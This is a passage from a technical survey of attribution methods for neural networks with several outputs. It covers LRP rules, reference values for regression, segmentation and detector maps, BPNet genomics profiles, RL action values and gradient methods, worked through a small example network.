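| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Analysed | Dropped for lack of a right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

On EvalPlus, another 43.3 percent dropped out because nobody could identify the program's first error. Overall, the percentages amount to about one failure in five. They are approximate because the paper's counts disagree: 20.8 percent of 265 is 55, but an appendix refers to "all 21 clean IFEval cases".

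In one analysed failure, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, was asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, but wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The contrast was between the comma and the word "and". In the map for this model, the word "commas" in the instruction does not count against the comma, although it clearly does in the map for the larger Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's error underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In other cases the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token.

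When the prompt map is uninformative, they build an attribution graph, which records how relevance flows between the hidden states of different layers. An ordinary backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden state but not how much of it came from each state in the layers above. Separating these contributions would take one backward pass for each upper state, which means many passes because the GAIA2 prompts average more than 12,000 tokens.

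Batching reduces the number of passes. Tan and colleagues make B copies of the lower layer's hidden states and run them forward together. They start relevance at a single upper state in each copy, different for every copy, so one backward pass traces B states without mixing them. For a prompt of 63 tokens, a batch of 16 cut the time from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds. For 1,508 tokens, the time fell from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds with a batch of 8 but rose to 3.5 with a batch of 16. Memory use grows in proportion to batch size. Tan and colleagues use batches only for hidden states, but the same method would give separate maps for several output heads in one pass, without the cancellation that comes from starting relevance at all the heads in a single copy.

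On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the prompt map alone seemed to explain most of the failures that Tan and colleagues analysed. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with the graph. In one of them, the model began its approximation of 1.0175 to the power of 20 with 1.40 instead of 1.41. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons, whereas their graphs add up the relevance of each whole hidden state.

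People reached these verdicts by looking at coloured text. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed in 47 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, on whether a map explained the failure. After the discussion, agreement rose to 88 percent on EvalPlus, the only benchmark for which the paper reports a second round.

A masking test on 60 failures supports the maps more firmly. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked prompt tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the variant that treats attention weights as constants, and 3.7 with the gradient. Both LRP variants succeeded in every case, and the gradient succeeded in 96.7 percent. The test requires the model to stop preferring the wrong token, but not to produce the right answer.

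It is less clear how much the contrast itself contributes. Tan and colleagues tried three alternative contrast pairs for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the most positive relevance stayed the same. They take this as a sign that their conclusions are stable, but it could equally mean that the map depends mostly on the wrong token and only slightly on what it is compared with. Comparing these maps with maps of the wrong token's logit alone would help decide between the two interpretations.

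Tan and colleagues also followed the same token pairs through larger models. On the IFEval failures, the 1.7-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 mostly preferred the right token, and the relevance of the instruction changed from non-negative to clearly negative. Tan and colleagues regard this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. Part of the shift is expected, however, because AttnLRP conserves relevance at least roughly, so when the logit difference becomes negative, relevance has to become more negative somewhere. The location of the change is more informative. Relevance shifted in the instruction, but also in the rest of the request and in the answer written so far, so the larger models' better choices did not come from the instruction alone.

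## Regression, pixel-wise and detection outputs

A logit difference has a natural zero, the point at which the network favours neither option. Many regression outputs have no such point. Suppose that head B predicts a temperature of 2 degrees Celsius. Adding a bias of 273 to the head converts the prediction to 275 kelvin. The temperature is the same and nothing in the trunk has changed, but the map for B can be very different:

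| Rule and scale | x1 | x2 | Left on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, Celsius | 4 | −2 | – |
| LRP-0, kelvin, bias in the denominator | 4 | −2 | 273 |
| LRP-0, kelvin, biases ignored | 550 | −275 | – |
| z⁺-rule, Celsius | 1 | 1 | – |
| z⁺-rule, kelvin, bias in the denominator | 1.99 | 1.99 | 271.03 |
| z⁺-rule, kelvin, biases ignored | 137.5 | 137.5 | – |

When the denominator includes the bias, LRP-0 assigns 273 units to the bias and gives the inputs the same shares as before. If the z⁺-rule excludes biases, h1 is the only positive contributor to head B, so it receives all 275 units and passes half to each input, although the inputs account for only 2 of the 275.

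The z⁺ map changes between Celsius and kelvin even with the bias in the denominator. In Celsius, h1 contributes 4 to an output of 2, so it receives a relevance of only 2. In kelvin, the negative contribution from h2 is tiny relative to the total, so h1 receives almost its full 4. The safest choice for a regression output with a large offset is therefore to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the last layer and count the bias.

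### Explaining a difference from a reference value

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should specify a reference value as part of the question. The quantity to explain is then g(x) = f(x) − ỹ, where f(x) is the prediction and ỹ is the reference. In the temperature example, a reference of 273 kelvin recovers the Celsius maps.

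Their example is an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900, in which the item sells for the higher bid. Relative to a price of zero, each bidder is responsible for roughly half of the price. But if the seller would not accept less than 1,000, only the higher bidder contributes to the 100 above that price.

Subtracting 1,000 from the output bias does not produce this answer. If LRP-0 includes the bias in its denominator, only the unexplained term changes. If it ignores the bias, the whole map shrinks but the bidders' proportions stay the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to change the proportions. One is to retrain a copy of the network to predict g(x) over a relevant range of values, with the output bias frozen so that the copy cannot simply shift its output. The other, called restructuring, rewrites the last two layers without changing what they compute.

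Restructuring looks for a set of hidden activations that would produce the reference value. It lowers all the activations by the same amount, stopping each at zero, until they do. For head A, with a reference of 3, the calculation is:

```
Activations             h1 = 4, h2 = 1      A = 4 + 2·1 = 6
Lowered by 1            h1 = 3, h2 = 0      A = 3 + 2·0 = 3
Difference to explain   h1: 1·1 = 1         h2: 1·2 = 2        total 3
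```

The relevance of h1 falls from 4 to 1, while that of h2 stays at 2. The reduction is deliberate, since large activations tend to represent coarse effects that the reference value should account for. LRP has no standard way to explain a ReLU with a constant subtracted, so the method replaces each such unit with three ordinary ReLUs that sum to the same value. For h1, the only active one is ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 3), which equals 1.

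With the z⁺-rule in the trunk and biases ignored, h1 sends 0.5 to each input and h2 sends 2 to x2, which gives the map (0.5, 2.5). Scaling the original z⁺ map for A down to a total of 3 would give (1, 2). Letzgus and colleagues judge such maps against the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. The Shapley value here is (0, 3), so the restructured map is closer to it than the scaled map.

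The improvement depends on the propagation rule. LRP-0 with biases in the denominator equals gradient times input, and rewriting a function does not change its gradient, so the map under this rule would still be (0, 6), with −3 assigned to a bias.

A network with several outputs must be restructured differently for each one, because the lowered activations depend on the head's weights. Each head then has its own version of the last trunk layer, so the heads no longer share all of their backward pass, and a single matrix M(x) no longer applies to all of them.

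Letzgus and colleagues tested both approaches on five small regression problems, using networks with 256 hidden units. In the table, random attributions with the correct total would have an error of 1. Each figure is an average over three reference values.

| Dataset | Scaled LRP map | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of eight numbers | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Linear function | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
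| Friedman (synthetic, nonlinear) | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston house prices | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Both beat scaling on every dataset. They tie on three of the five, so restructuring's overall lead comes from the other two. The remaining errors are fairly large. Subtracting an equal part of the reference from every feature did far worse than scaling, with errors as high as 47.

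For a larger test, Letzgus and colleagues restructured a network based on VGG16 that estimates age from a photograph. For a 96-year-old, every facial feature supported a high estimate when the reference age was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes did when it was 80. For a baby in a hat, raising the reference age made the hat and hairline more important. They suggest that the network processed the hat as white hair, but did not report whether removing the hat changed the estimate, which would have been an easy check.

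Their chemistry example shows a different weakness of retraining. SchNet, a graph network, predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. When they explained its predictions relative to zero, much of the relevance went to the atoms themselves, and the bonds were hard to tell apart. They then retrained the network with a new reference, the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. In the new map for paracetamol, the double bond and the aromatic ring stood out, as a chemist would expect.

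But the retrained network's predictions do not always match the original's. When Letzgus and colleagues stretched a carbon–oxygen bond in another molecule by 0.4 ångström, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. Their average errors on ordinary molecules were almost equal, at 0.017 and 0.015. A chemist may learn something about molecules from the clearer map, but it does not necessarily explain the original network's prediction.

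### Pixels and regions

A segmentation network computes a score for every class at every pixel, so explaining why it marked part of a street scene as a bus requires choosing which of these outputs to explain. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) assigns a starting relevance of 1 to the bus score at every pixel where "bus" is the highest-scoring class, and 0 to all other outputs. One can also limit the starting relevance to a region, such as the wheels, or give more weight to pixels where the network is more confident.

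The result is the sum of one map per pixel, so positive and negative relevance cancel between pixels as they do between heads. For example, if A and B were the bus scores at two pixels, x2 would have zero total relevance under LRP-0, even though it is the only input that supports A and it counts against B.

The sum also loses the connection between input pixels and output pixels. If part of the pavement has high relevance, the map does not show whether it mattered for the bus's edge or for its whole body. Mapping the edge and the interior separately would take only one more backward pass. With a rule that conserves relevance, a bus of 10,000 pixels also starts with a hundred times as much relevance as a pedestrian of 100 pixels, so comparing the two requires dividing each object's relevance by its number of pixels.

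The attribution starts from the pixels that the network labelled as bus, so the map covers only the parts of the bus that the network found. To explain why it missed the rest, one would start from the missed pixels, preferably propagating the bus score minus the score of the class predicted there.

### The class and position of a box

An object detector gives each box a score for every class and four numbers for its position and size. A perturbation method can combine the class scores and box coordinates into a single measure of similarity between detections, as *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2021) does. In LRP, it is easier to explain them separately, because evidence that a box contains a dog need not be evidence that the box should be wider.

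Tsunakawa, Kameya and colleagues (2019), in *Contrastive Relevance Propagation for Interpreting Predictions by a Single-Shot Object Detector*, designed a version of LRP for SSD, a detector that predicts classes and positions in one pass from layers of different resolutions. They found, as Gu and colleagues had for classifiers, that the z⁺-rule gave almost the same heatmap for "dog" and "cat". Their method treats the two kinds of output as follows:

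| Step | Class score | Position or size |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 on the chosen class | 1 on the chosen offset |
| Output layer | z⁺-rule | z⁺-rule if the offset is positive, negative contributions only if it is negative |
| Contrast in the layer below | Subtract the average relevance from the other classes | Subtract the average relevance from all the classes |
| Remaining layers | z⁺-rule | z⁺-rule |

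For a class score, this is nearly the same as CLRP. On the small network, the map for A is (−1/6, 1/6), which is CLRP's unclipped map (−1, 1) divided by the score of 6. Subtracting in the feature layer instead of at the output makes no difference, because every step is linear.

The sign-based switch is new. Suppose the horizontal offset of a box is −2, made up of −4 from one feature and 2 from another. The first feature is the reason the network moved the box left, but the z⁺-rule would give all the relevance to the second, which moved the box right. The switch avoids this by using negative contributions for negative outputs.

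An offset is a good quantity to explain because it measures how far the network moved or resized a preset box, so zero means no change. Absolute coordinates, like temperatures in kelvin, have no such useful zero. If a detector predicted them, the relevance map for a dog on the right of the image would have a larger total than the map for the same dog on the left, only because the dog's horizontal coordinate is larger.

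The contrast used for offsets is harder to justify. It subtracts class relevance from position relevance, leaving features that matter more for the box's position than for its contents. If the network uses a dog's head both to recognise the dog and to position the box, the head may disappear from the offset map.

Tsunakawa and colleagues applied the method to a trained SSD and photographs from Pascal VOC 2012. Their conference presentation analyses two errors, one in which the detector classified a dog as a sheep and one in which it wrongly moved a box up and to the left while enlarging it. For the second error, they made a separate map for each of the four offsets. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, credits the method with more precise and trustworthy heatmaps. Examples like the two error analyses can show that the maps differ between outputs,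 but not that the maps are correct.

### Following relevance through single channels

Attribution maps for boxes and masks often look like the box or mask itself, so they add little to the detector's output. Dreyer and colleagues therefore ask which internal features the network used and where those features appear in the image. Their method, L-CRP, extends concept relevance propagation (CRP). The contrastive method for SSD is also abbreviated CRP but is unrelated.

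The backward pass starts as usual, but at a chosen hidden layer it keeps the relevance of a single channel and sets the rest to zero before continuing to the input. In the small network, this separates head A's LRP-0 map into (2, 2) through h1 and (−2, 4) through h2. To find out what a channel represents, one looks at the training images in which it had the most relevance.

For a segmentation mask, L-CRP starts at the pixels of one class, as above. For a bounding box, it starts at the score of the predicted class and does not explain the box's coordinates. Dreyer and colleagues tested it on the segmentation networks UNet (CityScapes street scenes) and DeepLabV3+ (Pascal VOC), and on the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 (both MS COCO).

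They ranked the channels in a layer by relevance for one prediction, switched them off in that order and measured how far the output fell. The output was the class logit of a box or the average logit over a mask. These scores combine several layers and 100 predictions per network, and higher is better:

| Ranking of channels | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
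| LRP-γ | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| z⁺-rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Largest activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |

Relevance is clearly better than activation for finding the channels behind a particular object. This makes sense because a channel can be highly active due to another object in the picture. No single propagation rule is best. LRP-ε leads on both detectors, but the gradient leads on DeepLabV3+ and nearly ties with LRP-γ on UNet. Dreyer and colleagues consider LRP-γ a good compromise because it concentrates relevance in fewer channels. With LRP-γ, 80 percent of the relevance lay in 18 to 42 percent of the channels, compared with 44 to 68 percent using the largest activation.

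They also measured how much of a channel's positive relevance falls outside the object. To check this context score, they altered the background and recorded how much the channel's relevance changed. The correlation between the score and this change was between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on the network. But both quantities are based on relevance, so the correlation is better evidence that the method is consistent than that the network depends on the background.

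The experiments on the network's predictions are more convincing. YOLOv6 had apparently learned to use dogs as evidence for frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6 percent in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. The detector also relied more on people to detect surfboards than on surfboards to detect people. This matches the training data, where 97 percent of the surfboard pictures included a person but only 5 percent of the pictures with people included a surfboard.

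### Particles as nodes of a graph

MLPF, a graph network for particle physics, produces both class scores and regression outputs for every node. When protons collide, a detector records tracks left by charged particles and clusters of energy deposited by particles of all kinds. Particle-flow reconstruction combines these records into a list of particles. MLPF does this for up to about 5,000 detector elements per collision event. For each element, it predicts a particle type (charged hadron, neutral hadron, photon, electron, muon or none) and the particle's charge, energy, transverse momentum and two direction coordinates.

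Mokhtar, Kansal and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction*, adapted LRP to this network. Most of its layers are ordinary ones, to which the standard rules apply. The exception is a step in which each node collects information from its 16 nearest neighbours in a space that the network has learned. If A_jk is the strength of the connection from node j to node k and x_j is the activation of node j, the share of k's relevance that goes to j is

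x_j·A_jk / Σ x_m·A_mk,

with the sum over all nodes m that feed into k. This is LRP-0 with connection strengths in place of weights. As in the versions of LRP that treat attention weights as constants, no relevance goes to the connections themselves, so the map does not show why the network chose those neighbours.

Each output neuron of each node has its own relevance map over all features of all detector elements. An event with 5,000 elements, six predicted properties and eleven input features has at least 30,000 maps of 55,000 values each, although most values are zero because only the nearest neighbours receive relevance. That is too many maps to inspect individually, so Mokhtar and colleagues sampled up to five nodes per particle type from each event, sorted each node's neighbours by relevance and averaged the maps over many events. Processing the test set of 5,000 simulated events took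 about two days on one A100 GPU.

On average, the model made more use of neighbours when it correctly identified charged hadrons than when it correctly identified neutral ones. Mokhtar and colleagues suspect that this is because a charged hadron can leave several tracks. They were not surprised that the charge feature was also much more relevant for identifying charged hadrons. This is a useful but weak sanity check, since a method that simply multiplied activations by weights might well pass it.

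The published maps cover only the particle type. Maps for the regression outputs would have required some of the decisions that Letzgus and colleagues describe. Energy has a meaningful zero, so its value can serve as the starting relevance. But the azimuthal angle, one of the two direction coordinates, is measured around the beam from an arbitrary reference direction, and changing that reference would change the map's total and possibly its sign. Explaining the difference between the predicted angle and the detector element's own angle would make more sense.

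### Reducing a profile to one number

Genomics researchers have found a practical way to explain a network whose output is a whole curve. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained a network called BPNet to predict where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse stem cells. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help control which genes are active. BPNet takes a stretch of 1,000 DNA bases as input, and a shared trunk of convolutional layers feeds two heads for each protein. One head predicts the total number of sequencing reads, a measure of how much protein binds to the stretch. The other predicts the profile, which is how those reads are distributed over the 1,000 positions on each DNA strand.

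They used DeepLIFT, which explains one number at a time, as LRP does, but a profile has 2,000. Computing a map for each of them would be slow, so Avsec and colleagues combine them into a weighted sum:

profile score = Σ p_i · f_i

f_i is the logit at position i, and p_i is its softmax probability among all positions on the same strand. The method treats the probabilities as constants during the backward pass, so DeepLIFT needs only one pass to produce the same result as summing 2,000 separate maps, each weighted by its p_i. The equivalent in LRP is to set the initial relevance of each output i to p_i·f_i.

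If A and B are two positions in a profile, their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018. The LRP-0 map for the profile score is 0.982·(0, 6) + 0.018·(4, −2) = (0.07, 5.86), which is almost entirely the map for the peak. This suits binding profiles because biologists want to understand the peaks.

However, the formula keeps the common term that Lerma and Lucas exploited in image classifiers, so a base that raises all the logits equally would receive credit for a shape it did not affect. Subtracting the average logit from the score would solve this. In the two-position example, the map would become (−1.93, 3.86), which correctly shows that x1 flattens the peak.

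DeepLIFT's reference input was all zeros, a sequence with no base at any position, which cannot occur in real DNA. Avsec and colleagues chose it because the resulting maps correlated best with the changes in the predicted profile when they mutated individual bases. This bases the choice on the network's behaviour, but the mutation test therefore cannot serve as independent evidence for the maps.

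Each protein has its own map, and differences between the maps can suggest how the proteins bind. In a stretch of DNA that regulates the Oct4 gene, one short sequence received high scores for Oct4 and Sox2, which bind to it directly, and somewhat lower scores for Nanog and Klf4. Avsec and colleagues take this to mean that the sequence may help Nanog and Klf4 bind indirectly.

They then used the program TF-MoDISco to group high-scoring stretches from about 148,000 regions into 51 recurring patterns, or motifs. Eighteen were unusually long, and most of those came from repeated elements such as the remains of old viruses. The attribution scores marked only the shorter parts of each repeat that predicted binding, whereas a method that counts frequent sequences would report the whole repeat.

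Experimental data support BPNet's motifs. When other researchers removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells, the DNA regions that became less accessible matched BPNet's motif locations better than those from two traditional programs, MEME and HOMER. Avsec and colleagues used CRISPR to change a Nanog motif and a Sox2 motif in living cells, and confirmed a prediction that some of the proteins help others bind without being helped in return. Few attribution maps have been tested this way. However, the tests assess the network and its maps together, so they do not show how much the choice of profile score contributed.

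Attribution maps for the total-reads head warrant more caution than maps for the profile head because the predictions they explain are much less reliable. The predicted totals had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the measurements, compared with 0.94 between repeated experiments, while the profile predictions were about as accurate as a repeated experiment.

Other groups reduce their outputs differently. *Cross‐Species Prediction of Transcription Factor Binding by Adversarial Training* takes the largest value in the output vector before applying DeepLIFT. This explains only the highest peak, even if a second peak is nearly as high. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* computes separate scores for the profile and the total for each of five proteins, and identifies motifs from the scores for the total.

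*JASPAR 2026*, the latest edition of a standard database of binding motifs, used BPNet and DeepLIFT with TF-MoDISco to derive motifs for 240 human transcription factors. It trained a separate BPNet for each dataset instead of sharing a trunk among proteins. This takes more computation but prevents one protein's training data from influencing another protein's attribution map.

### Action values

A reinforcement learning agent often uses a network with one output per possible action. In a DQN, a common design, each output estimates the total future reward after taking that action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. If A = 6 and B = 2 are the values of moving left and right, an LRP map for A combines the reasons the situation is promising with the reasons left is better than right. Adding 100 to both values would make the situation more promising but wouldn't change the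 agent's choice. The LRP-0 map for the difference A − B, which is (−4, 8), explains only the choice.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used LRP to track what agents rely on during training. They compared four learning algorithms on the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. For each agent, they selected the neurons in the last hidden layer that held 90 percent of the relevance, made a map for each neuron, and added up the relevance on each object, such as the ball or the paddle. They averaged these totals over the same 50 game frames throughout training, so any change had to come from the network.

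Totals per object are easier to compare than heatmaps, but they can still lead to wrong conclusions about an agent's strategy. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that researchers had verified only 7 percent of such interpretations by experiment. They therefore changed the games, for example by recolouring the bricks in Breakout, to see whether agents with different relevance profiles coped differently. They also repeated their main analyses with gradient and perturbation methods.

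## Gradient-based methods on several outputs

Gradient methods need no propagation rules. They use derivatives, which every deep-learning library can already compute because training depends on them.

The Jacobian is the table of the rates at which each output changes with each input, with one row per output and one column per input. While both hidden units of the small network are active, A = 3·x2 and B = 4·x1 − x2, so its Jacobian is:

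```
         x1     x2
A         0      3
B         4     −1
```

One backward pass computes one row of the Jacobian. As in LRP, the user chooses a starting value for each output. Starting values of 1 for A and 0 for B give A's row. A 1 for both gives the sum of the rows, (4, 2), in which the two heads' opposite responses to x2 partly cancel. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the full Jacobian takes 1,000 backward passes but only one forward pass.

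If output B is a length, changing its unit from metres to millimetres multiplies its row of gradients by 1,000. Converting a temperature output from Celsius to kelvin does not change the row, because adding a constant does not affect a rate of change. Gradients therefore avoid the problem that arbitrary zero points cause for some LRP rules.

### From rates to contributions

The gradient measures how fast an output changes with each input, which can differ from how much each input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the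 total and the second only 10,000.

Most gradient methods therefore multiply the derivative by the input, or by the difference between the input and a baseline x′. In the table, S_c is the chosen output.

| Method | Score of feature i | What changes with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂S_c/∂x_i | The row of the Jacobian |
| SmoothGrad | Average of ∂S_c/∂x_i over copies of x with random noise | The row at every noisy copy |
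| Gradient × Input | x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i | The row of the Jacobian |
| Integrated Gradients | (x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂S_c/∂x_i on the straight line from x′ to x | The row at every point on the line, and the total |
| DeepLIFT | (x_i − x′_i) · multiplier of i | The multipliers in the head, but not those in the trunk |

The Integrated Gradients scores add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), the change in the chosen output c from the baseline x′ to the input x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property completeness.

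DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), has the same aim but needs only one backward pass. The user runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records every activation. Each connection's multiplier is its weight. Under DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, a ReLU's multiplier is the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. A feature's multiplier is the product of the multipliers along each path from the feature to the chosen output, summed over all paths.

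For the small network, the results are:

| Method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 3) | (4, −1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | (0.41, 2.48) | (3.45, −0.56) |
| Gradient × Input | (0, 6) | (4, −2) |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | (0, 6) | (4, −2) |
| DeepLIFT from zero | (0, 6) | (4, −2) |

SmoothGrad differs from the plain gradient because the noise switches h2 off in about a quarter of the copies. Within each copy, the same units are active for both heads, so one set of copies can be used for every output.

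The last three methods agree because the network has no biases. Multiplying both inputs by a number t between 0 and 1 also multiplies the sums inside h1 and h2 by t, which cannot change their signs. The same ReLUs are therefore active all the way from zero to the input, so the derivative is constant and averaging it along this line leaves it unchanged. For DeepLIFT, every baseline activation is zero, so an active ReLU has a multiplier of 1, the same as its derivative. The argument holds for every output of a ReLU network without biases, whatever its depth.

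### Grad-CAM and the last shared layer

Grad-CAM explains an output in terms of positions in a convolutional layer instead of pixels. Each channel of such a layer is a small image of activations, F_1, F_2 and so on. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the chosen output with respect to every value in a channel and averages these derivatives into one weight for the channel. The map is then

ReLU(w_1·F_1 + w_2·F_2 + …),

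which the software enlarges to the size of the image.

On the last trunk layer, all heads share the same channels, and only the channel weights depend on the head. Suppose the trunk of the small network scans a two-position image with inputs (1, 2) on the left and (0, 3) on the right, and each head sums its result over both positions. The channel weights are then 1 and 2 for A, and 1 and −2 for B.

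| Position | h1 | h2 | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Right | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 (−3 before the ReLU) |

The maps differ between the heads, but neither shows whether x1 or x2 mattered at a position. The final ReLU also hides the evidence against B, whose score is 2 − 3 = −1. Leaving out the ReLU makes more sense for a regression head, where a negative contribution is as informative as a positive one.

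The map cannot be finer than the layer it is computed from. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions for an image 224 pixels wide, so each value covers 32 by 32 pixels. An earlier layer gives a finer map, but the derivative may vary across positions within a channel there, and averaging it loses this variation. HiResCAM instead multiplies each activation by its own derivative.

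*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree if the layer being explained feeds directly into global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions, as is usual in image classifiers. Multi-task networks often have convolutional layers in their heads, so the two methods can disagree on the last trunk layer. Both methods approximate the output by a linear function. Cai's method adds second derivatives, which usually gave more accurate maps in tests on 12 ImageNet classifiers.

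### When LRP-0 equals Gradient × Input

LRP-0 gave the same maps for the small network, (0, 6) and (4, −2). Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, derive the equivalence by following relevance along a single path. For the path from A through h2 to x2, LRP-0 computes:

```
A · (h2·2 / A) · (x2·1 / h2)  =  x2 · 1 · 2  =  4
```

Each denominator is a neuron's activation, which cancels with the same activation in the numerator one step higher. This leaves the input times the weights on the path, which is that path's contribution to Gradient × Input.

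The cancellation requires the starting relevance to be the output's own value. If the network has biases, the denominators must include them to equal the activations. The activation function also matters, because LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z to pass relevance through a unit, while the gradient uses the slope f′(z). For an active ReLU, both are 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues require the activation functions to be piecewise linear, but this condition is slightly too broad. ReLU6, used in some networks for mobile phones, is a ReLU capped at 6. It is piecewise linear, but for an input of 8 its slope is 0 while f(z)/z is 0.75, so the methods differ. Ancona and colleagues restrict their version of the result to ReLUs. They also include the bias in the denominator and assume that the stabiliser ε is negligible.

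Ancona and colleagues prove a separate equivalence between LRP-ε and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline. This one does require a network without biases, but it allows any activation function with f(0) = 0, such as tanh. LRP-ε can fail badly with a sigmoid. At z = 0.01 the sigmoid's slope is 0.25, whereas f(z)/z is about 50, and they found that the maps concentrated on a few features.

Multiplication also breaks the equivalence. If a neuron computes g·s, Gradient × Input assigns the whole product to each of g and s, which doubles the total. For this reason, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, consider Ancona and colleagues' LSTM results inconclusive, since LRP had relied on ordinary gradients at the gates. Attention layers in transformers also multiply signals, so AttnLRP and Gradient × Input are different methods there.

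### What a bias changes

A small bias in the trunk is enough to make the methods give different attributions. If h2 has a bias of −0.5, its activation falls from 1 to 0.5, and the outputs become A = 5 and B = 3.

| Method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, or LRP-0 with biases in the denominator | (0, 6) | (4, −2) |
| Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT from zero | (1, 4) | (3, 0) |

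The derivatives at the input have not changed, so the Gradient × Input maps still add up to 6 and 2. The outputs differ from these sums by −1 and 1 because of the bias. Integrated Gradients starts from zero, where h2 is off. The unit switches on halfway to the input, so its effect is halved. DeepLIFT also halves the effect, but in one step, because the sum inside h2 rises by 1 (from −0.5 to 0.5) while its activation rises by 0.5.

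The shared unit h2 thus changes both heads' maps in opposite directions, because A and B depend on it with opposite signs. For B, the two approaches also measure different effects of x2. One gives −2 because raising x2 at this input lowers B. The other covers the whole path from zero, over which x2's positive contribution through h1 and negative contribution through h2 cancel.

(LRP-0 with biases left out of the denominators also gives (1, 4) and (3, 0). This version matches DeepLIFT from zero in any ReLU network whose hidden units have zero or negative biases and whose outputs have none.)

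Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT come apart only when a second nonlinear layer follows. If A then passes through another ReLU with a bias of −2, its value is 3, and the maps for it are:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT from zero | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |

The new ReLU switches on at the same halfway point as h2. Integrated Gradients therefore accumulates derivatives only where both units are active, where x1 has no net effect. DeepLIFT averages each unit separately and multiplies the averages, so it doesn't account for them switching on together. Ancona and colleagues nevertheless found the two methods highly correlated in their experiments, except on networks with multiplicative gates.

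### Logits and probabilities as targets

The gradient of a softmax probability already includes the gradients of the other classes' logits. As in the formula from *ECSEL*, it equals the class's probability times the difference between the gradient of its own logit and the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients. With two classes, this is p_A·p_B times the difference between the two logits' gradients. For the small network, p_A·p_B is 0.018.

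| Target and method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, Gradient × Input | (0, 6) | (4, −2) |
| Logit, average map over classes subtracted | (−2, 4) | (2, −4) |
| Probability, Gradient × Input | (−0.07, 0.14) | (0.07, −0.14) |
| Probability, Integrated Gradients from zero | (−0.48, 0.96) | (0.48, −0.96) |
| Log-odds, Gradient × Input | (−4, 8) | (4, −8) |

The gradient maps of softmax probabilities are contrastive without any further step. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, their maps add up to zero over all the classes, and backpropagating from all the probabilities at once produces a blank map. A sigmoid only multiplies the logit's gradient by p·(1 − p), so it adds no contrast between classes.

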